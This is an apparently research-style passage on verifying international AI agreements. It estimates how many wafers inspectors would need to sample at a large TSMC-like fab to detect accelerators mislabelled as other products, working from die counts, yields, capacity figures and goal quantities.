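# How many wafers must inspectors sample to find undeclared AI accelerators in a leading-edge chip fab?

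## What would be hidden in the fab, and what would inspectors check?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The largest AI systems use many thousands of them at once, and only a few factories have the machines and know-how to make the most advanced ones. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would therefore have each state declare the accelerators it makes and have inspectors track them from then on.

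Such a system depends on honest declarations. A state that wanted undeclared accelerators could have a declared factory make extra ones and record them as a different product. It would not need a secret factory, which would be very hard to build. Inspectors could look for the extra accelerators by drawing finished wafers at random and comparing each one with the factory's records. The number of wafers they would have to draw depends mostly on how many the factory makes and how many the state would have to mislabel to get a useful number of accelerators.

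### From wafer to accelerator

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, discs of very pure silicon 300 mm across. It prints many copies of a chip on each wafer. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer onto a small patch of the wafer, then moves from patch to patch until it has covered the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern in or lay down new material, and the wafer returns to lithography for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so a wafer spends months in the fab.

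Each copy of the chip is a die. The machine can print at most 26 by 33 mm in one exposure. This is called the reticle limit, and designers of accelerators tend to use nearly all of it. The wafer has the area of 82 dies of that size, or 858 square millimetres each, but only about 60 whole dies fit because rectangles leave unusable space around the edge of a circle. A phone processor is around 100 square millimetres, so more than 600 fit on a wafer.

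Some dies are faulty, and the yield is the fraction good enough to use. It is usually lower for big dies than for small ones on the same production line, because a big die is more likely to contain a flaw.

Wafers travel through the fab in lots, usually of 25, and the fab's software records which product each lot carries and which step comes next. The industry measures a fab's size in wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins processing in a month.

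After the last layer, machines test the dies and a saw cuts the wafer apart. A packaging plant, often on another site, then mounts the good dies in the finished product. For an accelerator, it also adds high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the compute dies. If an accelerator uses two compute dies, each at the reticle limit, and the yield is 60%, the 60 die sites on a wafer give 36 usable dies, enough for 18 accelerators. A lot of 25 wafers gives enough for 450.

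### The declaration and the violation

Suppose an agreement is in force. The fab gives inspectors a list of every wafer it finishes and the product on each. Before the wafers are cut into chips, the inspectors draw a random sample from the whole list, including the great majority of wafers that supposedly have nothing to do with AI, and check that each sampled wafer matches its record.

Sampling is useful only if the fab commits to its list before it learns which wafers will be inspected, and keeps finished wafers long enough for inspectors to examine them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) similarly suggests a minimum holding period between receiving and shipping for chips in data centres and storage, so that an operator cannot always claim that the chips in question have just left. The suggestion is modelled on a practice of the International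 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants.

The violation inspectors would look for is a diverted wafer, meaning a wafer of undeclared accelerators that the fab's records list as something else. The fab would most naturally list it as a wafer of phone processors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that some of the manufacturing processes behind AI chips also produce smartphone chips, so the two products can plausibly share a building.

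Diverted wafers of this kind stay on the list, and only their label is false. The total number of wafers is correct and matches purchases of blank silicon. The fab would eventually have to explain why some phone processors never reached a customer, but it could blame scrap or a month of low yield. Leaving the wafers off the list altogether would be a different violation, and no sample from the list would find it.

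Scher and colleagues give two answers on whether an inspector would recognise a diverted wafer. In discussing precedents, they say chip production is harder to monitor than missile production because a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function. In their notes on the same article, they say AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory doesn't help at the wafer stage because the packaging plant has not yet added it. Inspectors can use die size instead, and a glance may be enough to tell a wafer with 60 large dies from one with 600 small ones.

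A cleverer fab would pick a cover product with dies of similar size to the accelerator's, such as a large server processor, and inspectors would then need to examine the circuits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says they could infer performance characteristics from the chip's design files or from an independent teardown. Either method would be slower and more intrusive than looking at the grid of dies on a wafer.

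### Why a random sample can work

Inspectors could examine only a small fraction of the 1.2 million wafers the reference fab finishes each year, but that can be enough to find undeclared accelerators. If the fab diverts one wafer in 200, it makes 108,000 undeclared accelerators a year on 6,000 wafers. Inspectors who sample 1,000 wafers over that year check less than 0.1% of the output but find five diverted wafers on average. Finding one is enough, so the fab avoids detection only if none of the 6,000 is caught.

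Small violations would be much harder to detect. Ten diverted wafers would yield 180 accelerators, but the same 1,000 draws would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

Inspectors looking for hidden chips outside the fab also need fewer checks when there are more chips to find. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates how many sites they would have to visit each year for a 95% chance of finding at least one part of a covert training run within two years. With 16 chips at each site, and assuming that a visit to the right site always succeeds, they would need 24,112 visits a year for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and 267 for a run a hundred times larger.

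So the inspectors have to choose a goal quantity in advance, which is the number of undeclared accelerators they mean to be able to detect. Existing proposals imply very different values. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, an accelerator introduced in 2022. A single diverted wafer would exceed that threshold, since each of its 18 accelerators has about twice the compute silicon of an H100, and no affordable random sample will reliably find one wafer in 1.2 million.

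*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on larger uses, which it defines as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Five thousand accelerators would take about 280 wafers. That is still a small fraction of a year's output, but sampling would have some chance of finding them. Sampling works best against a state that wants hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

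### What proposals for AI agreements say about fabs

The literature often mentions fab inspection, usually in a paragraph or two. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which three include inspections of chip fabs and six include some form of production tracking.

Many of the proposed checks concern quantity. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to calculate an upper bound on its output. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have inspectors use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production. They rate this as highly feasible and ready in less than a year.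 Baker adds instruments on the chip-making machines, tracking of the fab's material purchases, and permanent monitoring of what leaves the site.

These measures would work well against a fab that makes 110,000 wafers a month but reports 100,000. They would work less well against a fab that correctly reports a total of 100,000 but mislabels 500 wafers, because inspectors at the gate would have to open the boxes and identify what was inside.

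The proposals do include random sampling, but mostly to check the design and security of chips rather than to find undeclared ones. Wasil and colleagues would let inspectors examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, to see whether they contain the control mechanisms the states have agreed on. Scher and Thiergart want international inspectors to confirm that a few randomly selected chips follow the approved design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write mainly about the security processors that would enforce rules on an accelerator. They call for detailed imaging to compare the chip with its expected design, and for a programme that gives randomly chosen devices to security researchers to attack.

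In all these cases the inspector already knows what kind of chip is being examined and checks whether the fab has built it correctly. An inspector looking for a diverted wafer has to sample the phone processors as well. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) comes closer to this kind of search. It lists fab inspections as a way to verify that a plant makes only authorised designs, or stays under a maximum number of chips.

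Aarne and Petrie also mention that relabelling could be prevented by locking manufacturing machines to one design and requiring a representative of the international body to authorise any change. That may suit a line devoted to a single security chip, but a large commercial fab switches between many customers' products, so the representative would have to authorise changes throughout the day.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the fullest legal text on production. Its Article VI would require monitoring of AI chip production from fabrication onwards, including logic dies, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly. Production would have to stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. The draft cites as precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors stand at the gates of a former missile plant and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles big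 enough to carry a missile. It leaves the methods for monitoring chips to an annex that nobody has written yet.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that this kind of chip tracking, together with controls on transfers and fabs, would be technically sufficient today to control new chips, because the supply chain is concentrated in very few firms and states could halt production in the worst case. This seems right for chips that enter the tracking system, but a wafer that the fab has recorded as phone processors would never enter it unless somebody also checked the wafers outside the system.

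Wasil and colleagues don't say how many chips to sample, and Scher and Thiergart ask only for a "small number". The most directly relevant recent work, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), surveys techniques for checking that a chip's design and manufacture are what they should be. It concludes that no single technique protects well enough, and recommends stricter checks for the chips where a successful attack would do most harm. It focuses mainly on sabotaged or altered hardware, which is a related problem to undeclared output.

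Besides the numbers for visits to hidden sites, Baker gives a formula and rough estimates for inspections of finished AI chips. A similar calculation will work for wafers once we specify the size of the fab and what each wafer contains.

### The reference case

The calculation assumes a hypothetical large, leading-edge fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and, for simplicity, finishes all of them. Every diverted wafer is on the list under a false product name. Inspectors sample from the whole list, and each wafer is equally likely to be drawn. The initial assumption is that they recognise any diverted wafer they draw.

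In the table, "measured" marks a physical standard or a machine specification, "estimated" marks a figure calculated from others, and "assumed" marks a round number chosen as realistic. The yield is among the least certain figures because fabs keep their yields confidential.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer diameter | 300 mm | Measured (industry standard) |
| Reticle limit | 26 × 33 mm | Measured (machine specification) |
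| Wafer starts | 100,000 a month, or 1.2 million a year | Assumed |
| Wafers per lot | 25 | Assumed (the usual size) |
| Die sites per wafer | 60 | Estimated (from wafer and die area, less losses at the rim) |
| Yield | 60% | Assumed |
| Compute dies per accelerator | 2 | Assumed (as in Nvidia's Blackwell design) |
| Accelerators per wafer | 18 | Estimated (60 × 0.6 ÷ 2) |

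## How many AI accelerators could a large fab make in a month?

The reference fab could make about 1.8 million accelerators a month if it made nothing else. No fab works like that today, and packaging plants could not keep up with one that did. But diverting even 1% of the fab's capacity could produce about 18,000 accelerators a month.

The estimate depends on how many wafers the fab starts each month, the number of die sites per wafer, the yield, and the number of dies per accelerator. Outsiders can calculate die sites fairly accurately from geometry, and chip designers usually announce how many dies they use. Outsiders have to infer wafer starts from revenue and press leaks, and they know least about yield.

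### Wafer starts at TSMC

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity, so a realistic large fab has to resemble one of TSMC's. The company's newest processes in volume production are called 3 nm and 2 nm. The industry calls each generation a node, and a smaller number means a newer node, though the numbers no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip.

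TSMC doesn't publish wafer starts for each node, so the monthly figures come from suppliers talking to the press. The news site TechNode puts 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) gives nearly 150,000 for the first half of the year. The two figures are compatible if 150,000 is an average, because TrendForce also reports a capacity of only about 130,000 early in the year. TrendForce's sources say TSMC could reach 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter.

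The 2 nm process is newer and growing faster. TrendForce reports 50,000 to 60,000 wafer starts a month in the first half of 2026, and nearly 100,000 by the end of the year. *TSMC and the Race for 2nm Capacity* (Nenni, 2026) gives forecasts from 80,000 to 140,000 for the same date. Nenni is scornful of press reports about which customers have booked that capacity, which is a reason for some caution about other press reports that rely on suppliers.

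Revenue provides a separate check. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, and arrives at 400,000 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 133,000 a month. It also cites a figure of about 385,000 for the same quarter, or 128,000 a month, from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The supplier figures in TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) are close to both estimates, at 120,000 to 130,000 a month at the end of 2025. Global Semi Research's *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (2026), which relies on an interview with an unnamed expert, puts TSMC above 150,000 by then, which looks too high.

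The same method gives a rougher answer for the third quarter of 2026. 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*, reports that TSMC's revenue was about $46.7 billion and that 3 nm accounted for 33% of wafer sales. If all the revenue came from wafers at 2025 prices, TSMC would have shipped about 257,000 wafers a month at 3 nm. But some of the revenue comes from packaging and other services, and prices have risen. Allowing 15% for each lowers the estimate to about 190,000, a little above what the suppliers report. The 2 nm share of wafer revenue also rose to 8%, from the 3% that TSMC (2026) reported for the second quarter, which confirms that 2 nm production is growing quickly.

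A fab's output can fall below its capacity because machines can stand idle, but the difference is currently small. S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC used 96.6% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

### A building, a site and a node

The word "fab" can mean one production building or a whole campus, and press reports often give combined capacity for a process node that TSMC runs at several campuses. Inspectors would need to know whether an agreement covers a building, a campus or a node, because that determines how many wafers are on their list.

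TSMC builds its large sites in phases, each with its own cleanroom. When it broke ground on Fab 18 in southern Taiwan, TSMC (2018) said the first three phases would make more than a million wafers a year in total, or about 28,000 a month per phase. Global Semi Research gives 25,000 a month as the standard size of a phase. Fab 18 now has eight phases, and TSMC says each has 58,000 square metres of cleanroom, about twice as much as a standard logic fab. If each phase starts 25,000 wafers a month, the site could start 200,000 a month.

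Global Semi Research counts all eight phases as 3 nm capacity. TSMC says Fab 18 makes both 5 nm and 3 nm chips, so some of the 200,000 wafers are probably 5 nm. The site total and the 3 nm total happen to be similar, but they cover different sets of wafers.

A chipmaker can also spread production at one node across several sites. TSMC is expanding 2 nm production in five buildings, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung, at opposite ends of Taiwan. An inspector at one site would see only part of the 100,000 wafers a month that TSMC expects to start at 2 nm.

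Some wafers move between sites partway through production. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC has shifted some of the process steps for 3 nm wafers to other fabs because its main 3 nm lines are full. A site's list would therefore have to say where each wafer started and finished. Otherwise, the same wafer could appear on two sites' lists or on neither.

The reference case assumes 100,000 wafer starts a month at one site. TSMC classifies a fab as "mini" at about 10,000 wafers a month, "mega" at about 25,000 and "giga" at more than 100,000, so the reference fab is at the bottom of the largest class. Its capacity equals that of four phases, or half of Fab 18, or roughly all the 2 nm capacity TSMC will have by the end of 2026.

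A figure higher than 100,000 wafers a month would also have been defensible. TSMC's six giga fabs have a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers a year, an average of about 180,000 a month each, although that includes much older processes that nobody would use for a modern accelerator. But even at 100,000 a month, the reference fab would make 1.2 million wafers a year, nearly a third of the 3.8 million that Epoch AI estimates all the world's fabs made at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025.

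These totals will soon be out of date. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) forecasts that TSMC's combined capacity at 2 nm and 3 nm will exceed 400,000 wafers a month by 2028. Much of the growth will come from new phases and new sites, so inspectors will have more places to visit and each list will be longer.

### How much of the output is already AI chips

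Two widely quoted estimates of AI's share of wafer production seem to conflict. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026.

Epoch AI's 12% is the four designers' share of all wafers made at 3 nm to 5 nm. It estimates that total at 3.2 to 3.5 million, so the designers' share is about 400,000 wafers. In a newer account of its method, Epoch AI hardly changes the designers' wafer count but lowers their share to about 10%, mostly because it compares their wafers with total production from a later period, when output was higher.

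Most of those wafers were not 3 nm, because Nvidia made its Blackwell accelerators, the main product of 2025, on a variant of the 5 nm process. Phones and laptops used most of the 3 nm capacity, and Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. The main accelerator families are moving to 3 nm in 2026: Nvidia's Rubin (the successor to Blackwell), the latest versions of Google's TPU, and Amazon's Trainium3.

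The move between nodes can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 400,000 AI wafers in 2025 had been 3 nm, they would have been only 28% of the 1.42 million 3 nm wafers that Epoch AI estimates for that year. The rest comes from growth in demand and from Chiam and colleagues' broader definition, which includes the ordinary processors that sit beside accelerators in a server and the networking chips that connect them. If TSMC starts about 1.9 million 3 nm wafers in 2026, just under 60% of them would be around 1.1 million wafers, nearly a full year's output for the reference fab.

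A fab that already makes accelerators has the process, masks and trained staff that a violator needs, but it might have fewer other products to use as cover. Chiam and colleagues put smartphone chips at 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026, which is still enough to hide undeclared accelerators among. They expect AI's share of the node to reach 86% in 2027, as phone makers move to 2 nm or lose their production slots. At a 3 nm fab where most wafers are accelerators, a false "phone processor" label would attract more attention than at a 2 nm fab full of phone chips.

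### How many dies fit on a wafer

Engineers often use a simple approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer:

N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term, the wafer's area divided by the die's area, is the number of dies the wafer would yield if no silicon were wasted. The second term subtracts the dies that the wafer's edge cuts through. It is the wafer's circumference divided by √(2S), the diagonal of a square die.

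A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 square millimetres and a circumference of 942 mm. Nvidia's H100 die is 814 square millimetres, so the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies per wafer. A die at the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres gives 82.4 − 22.8, or about 60. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres gives 706.9 − 66.6, or about 640.

Big dies leave much more of the wafer unused. Lost space at the edge reduces the number of dies per wafer by 28% for dies at the reticle limit and by 9% for the phone processor.

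The formula doesn't account for the wafer's rim, where fabs can't make good chips. Epoch AI allows for an unusable border of 3 mm, which reduces the effective diameter to 294 mm and the number of dies to about 57 if they are reticle-sized, or about 60 if they are the size of the H100's. The reference value of 60 die sites is therefore about 5% too high for an accelerator with the largest possible dies and about right for one with H100-sized dies. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about yield.

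### How many of the dies work

A single speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin a die. Suppose that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then has A × D defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

This is the Poisson formula for the chance of zero events when the average number is known. It implies that larger dies are less likely to be free of defects. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a one-square-centimetre phone processor has a 90% chance of having no defects, an H100-sized die of 8.14 square centimetres has a 44% chance, and a die at the reticle limit has a 42% chance.

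Real defects tend to cluster, which raises the yield because several defects on the same die spoil only that die. A common correction replaces the formula with (1 + AD/α)<sup>−α</sup>, where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2, the yield of a reticle-sized die at the same defect density rises from 42% to 49%.

Current defect densities are as confidential as yields, so the 0.1 is an illustrative round number. We can instead infer defect density from an assumed yield. Epoch AI assumes yields of 50% to 85% for advanced chips, with larger dies towards the lower end. For a reticle-sized die, the Poisson formula gives about 0.08 defects per square centimetre at a 50% yield, 0.06 at the reference yield of 60%, and 0.02 at 85%.

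But a die with defects can still be usable. An accelerator consists largely of identical processing blocks, and the designer can switch off a few faulty ones and sell the chip with the rest. A complete H100 die has 144 such blocks, and Nvidia sells its standard server version with 132 of them switched on, so a die with a defect in one block can still become an ordinary H100.

This raises the usable share considerably. Suppose that 40% of a reticle-sized die consists of blocks the chip can work without, and that a defect anywhere else is fatal. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, only the other 5.15 square centimetres must be defect-free, so the usable share is exp(−0.515), or about 60%. A fab therefore doesn't have to be exceptionally clean to reach the reference yield. It could reach 60% at 0.06 defects per square centimetre without switching anything off, or at 0.1 with a fairly modest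 amount of repair.

Inspectors would not know which of these applies at the fab they are inspecting, and a violator would have reason to underreport its yield. A state making accelerators for its own use could also use dies that Nvidia would never sell, such as those with only 100 of 144 blocks working.

### From dies to accelerators

At the reference value of 18 accelerators per wafer, a fab that used all 100,000 of its monthly wafers for accelerators would make 1.8 million a month, or 21.6 million a year.

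Packaging losses would slightly reduce this number. When packaging fails, the plant loses the good dies already attached. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of packages survive in TSMC's mature version of the process, and somewhat fewer in the newer version for accelerators with several large dies. At 95%, the wafer would yield 17 accelerators instead of 18. The reference case does not include this loss.

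Public estimates for real products vary more than that. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC gave a quarter of its 2026 smartphone wafers at 3 nm (about 109,000 wafers) to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. That is about 14 TPUs per wafer, not far from the reference case, but only about six Rubins.

Six Rubins per wafer is surprisingly few. A Rubin has two reticle-sized compute dies, so if those were the only 3 nm silicon it needed, barely a fifth of the die sites on each wafer would end up in a finished product. Early yields may be that poor, or the estimate may also include wafers for other parts. Rubin also has smaller chiplets for input and output, and Nvidia's servers contain processors and network switches that TSMC makes on the same node. Chiam and colleagues don't explain the conversion. Six per wafer is a sensible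 low case, but it is probably too low for a state that wants only the accelerators and can get its other chips elsewhere.

The top of Epoch AI's range, a yield of 85%, is a convenient high case. It gives 51 usable dies and 25 complete accelerators. That yield would be excellent for such large dies, although a mature process with plenty of repair might achieve it.

| Scale of production | Wafers a month | Low case (6 per wafer) | Reference (18 per wafer) | High case (25 per wafer) |
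|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase | 25,000 | 150,000 | 450,000 | 625,000 |
| Reference fab | 100,000 | 600,000 | 1.8 million | 2.5 million |
| TSMC's 3 nm node, early in the fourth quarter of 2026 | 180,000 | 1.1 million | 3.2 million | 4.5 million |
| All eight phases of Fab 18 | 200,000 | 1.2 million | 3.6 million | 5 million |

The Rubin CPX, which Nvidia announced in September 2025, has a single reticle-sized compute die rather than two (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025, *Another Giant Leap*). At the reference yield, a wafer would give 36 of them. Each has 60% of the computing speed of the standard two-die Rubin in 4-bit arithmetic, so the wafer would provide about 20% more computing power than a wafer of standard Rubins. However, the CPX can read only 2 terabytes of memory a second, against 20.5 for the standard Rubin, because Nvidia designed it for the stage of running a model in which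 the chip processes the user's prompt.

A violator might accept that drawback. The CPX uses ordinary graphics memory and a conventional package, so it needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor CoWoS, TSMC's process for mounting that memory and the compute dies on a shared piece of silicon. Both have been scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of each in 2025, but only 12% of its advanced wafers.

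Packaging capacity would keep the reference fab well below 1.8 million two-die accelerators a month. Two reticle-sized dies and eight 11 by 11 mm stacks of high-bandwidth memory cover about 2,680 square millimetres. The formula for dies per wafer gives 13 or 14 packages of that size on a 300 mm packaging wafer, before any losses. Making 1.8 million accelerators a month would therefore take about 135,000 packaging wafers, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's entire packaging capacity to be between 90,000 and 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026.

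Packaging capacity would not limit a small diversion. In the earlier example, diverting one wafer in 200 would yield 9,000 accelerators a month. These would need fewer than 700 packaging wafers, less than 1% of TSMC's capacity.

### What a wafer is worth in computing power

The number of accelerators is a poor measure of what a state could do with them, because one generation can be several times as fast as the one before. Converting to H100-equivalents corrects for this. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 reaches about 2 petaflops (2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second) in the 8-bit arithmetic that developers often use to train and run models. The B200, a Blackwell accelerator with two compute dies, reaches 4.5 petaflops. Both figures are for "dense" calculations and exclude the doubling that Nvidia advertises for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

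One B200 is therefore about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and the ratio is the same in 16-bit arithmetic. At 18 accelerators per wafer, a wafer provides about 41 H100-equivalents and a lot of 25 wafers about 1,000. The fab could make about 4.1 million H100-equivalents a month.

The B200 suits the reference case because it has the same two-die layout and, according to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia will still ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. It is a cautious choice for a 3 nm fab. Nvidia has announced 1.2 exaflops (1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second) of 8-bit training performance for a rack of 72 Rubins, which is almost 17 petaflops each, or more than eight H100-equivalents.

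The low case in the table has fewer accelerators per wafer than the reference case, but more computing power. Its six Rubins are equivalent to about 50 H100s, while the reference wafer's 18 B200s are equivalent to about 41. A wafer that yielded 18 Rubins would be equivalent to about 150. Most of Rubin's advantage on this measure comes from circuits designed for low-precision arithmetic. The advantage is considerably smaller in 16-bit calculations, so a state that wanted the chips for work requiring higher precision would gain less.

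## What share of its wafers would a violator need to divert?

To make 100,000 undeclared accelerators a year, a violator would have to divert 0.46% of the reference fab's wafers, or about one in 216. Making a thousand a year would take 56 of the 1.2 million wafers the fab produces annually, and making a million would take nearly 5% of them.

Inspectors can easily calculate this share once they have chosen a goal quantity, but choosing one is harder because nobody knows how much hidden computing power would be dangerous. Four goals, each ten times the last, cover most of the range between the strictest proposals and the largest AI systems that exist today.

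### How many hidden accelerators would matter?

The strictest limit, 16 H100-equivalents in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, is too low for wafer sampling to enforce. But the draft would also require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and prohibit runs above 10<sup>24</sup>.

The reference accelerator is modeled on the B200, and a thousand B200s could complete a prohibited run in about five days. Each performs at most 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume half of peak speed when they estimate training costs. At that rate, a thousand B200s perform 2.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 444,000 seconds. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years. So 1,000 accelerators is a reasonable lowest goal, since that is roughly the number at which breaking the training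 limit becomes quick and easy.

The resulting model would not necessarily be dangerous. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose because it is uncertain where the danger begins. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about four and five times as much computation, respectively.

The next goal, 10,000 accelerators, is slightly above the scale Baker and colleagues focus on, which is thousands of chips running for months. They chose that scale so that states could oversee the most advanced AI without intruding on smaller projects. In three months at half of peak speed, 10,000 B200s would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 170 times the limit in the draft agreement. These chips would give the state the computing power of 23,000 H100s, about a quarter of the roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2023,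 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

A goal of 100,000 accelerators roughly matches the size of the largest AI systems in early 2025, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts at more than 100,000 chips each. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025 and 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months.

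The largest site in late 2026 is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts that at 7% of Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 must have about 1.2 million.

A hundred thousand B200s would provide 230,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of Colossus 2 and about as much as the largest site had in the first half of 2025. The same number of Nvidia's newer Rubins would provide about 830,000, or 70% of Colossus 2. A goal of 100,000 chips is therefore still a fair approximation of a frontier cluster if the violator can make the newest chips. To match Colossus 2 with B200s, the violator would have to divert about 28,000 wafers, or 2.3% of the reference fab's annual output.

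The comparison may understate what a covert project could do with a smaller site. Epoch AI lists three companies as users of Colossus 2, and they presumably have many jobs to run. A state could devote all its hidden chips to a single job.

The highest goal is a million accelerators, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and a noticeable fraction of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were operating. It expects computing capacity to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which suggests a total of 40 to 60 million at the end of that year.

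Extrapolating sales growth gives a similar number. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, buyers would add another 33 million in 2026, bringing the stock to about 53 million. These figures are rough, since most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

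A million hidden accelerators would therefore be around 5% of the world's AI computing power, but they could increase a particular country's total by a much larger percentage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If China has 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, another 2.3 million would increase its total by roughly half.

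Comparing a violator's chips with the world stock also means assuming that everyone else can use theirs freely. Under an agreement that restricts AI development, inspectors would monitor the declared chips, so a state with 10,000 hidden ones might have the world's only large cluster that could be used for unrestricted training. This is a good reason to prefer a low goal quantity, even though 10,000 accelerators would add very little to the world's supply.

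### From accelerators to wafers

Let G be the number of accelerators the violator wants in a year. If each needs n compute dies, and a wafer has S die sites and a yield of Y, the violator must divert

W = nG / (S × Y)

wafers a year. In the reference case this is 2G / (60 × 0.6), which is simply G divided by the 18 accelerators per wafer. Dividing W by 1.2 million gives the share of the fab's output.

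| Accelerators a year | H100-equivalents | Comparable to | Wafers a year | Share of reference fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,300 | A cluster that completes a prohibited training run in five days | 56 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 23,000 | The "large-scale" use in Baker and colleagues | 556 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 230,000 | The largest AI data centre in the first half of 2025 | 5,556 | 0.46% |
| 1 million | 2.3 million | About 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 | 55,556 | 4.6% |

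To reach the smallest goal, a violator would need to mislabel three of the 48,000 lots that the reference fab finishes in a year. The 100,000 goal would require mislabelling four or five lots a week, and the highest goal about six lots a day.

The highest goal, diverting 55,556 wafers, would also be hard to hide from ordinary accounting. A wafer has room for about 640 phone processors, so up to 35 million would be missing, and the fab would have to invent customers for them or report implausibly bad yields all year. Diverting 56 wafers would leave at most 36,000 processors missing, which a bad week on the production line could explain. Random sampling is probably most useful for the two middle goals, where the diversion is too small to stand out in the totals but still involves hundreds or thousands of wafers.

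A violator would need to divert the same number of wafers whatever the fab's size, so they would make up a smaller share of a larger fab's output. At a single phase that starts 25,000 wafers a month, 5,556 diverted wafers would be 1.9% of annual output. Across all of TSMC's 3 nm production, at 180,000 wafers a month, they would be 0.26%. The share could therefore differ sevenfold depending on whether the agreement defines a fab as a single phase or as all of TSMC's 3 nm production.

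However, a country with several small sites could spread undeclared production among them. Suppose it has four sites and the agreement sets a separate goal of 100,000 accelerators for each. The country could make 90,000 undeclared accelerators at every site, 360,000 in total, without reaching the goal at any of them. The goal should therefore apply to the whole country, with inspectors dividing their effort among its sites.

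A state could also spread its violation over time. Making 25,000 accelerators a year for four years would take only 0.12% of the reference fab's wafers each year and produce 100,000 in total. Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, so most of the early chips would still work. But they would be well behind the newest accelerators by then, which limits the benefit of producing them slowly.

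### Poor yield makes hiding harder

Halving the yield doubles the number of wafers a violator needs. At the reference fab, making 100,000 accelerators would take 4,000 wafers at an 85% yield (25 accelerators per wafer) and 11,111 wafers at a 30% yield (nine per wafer).

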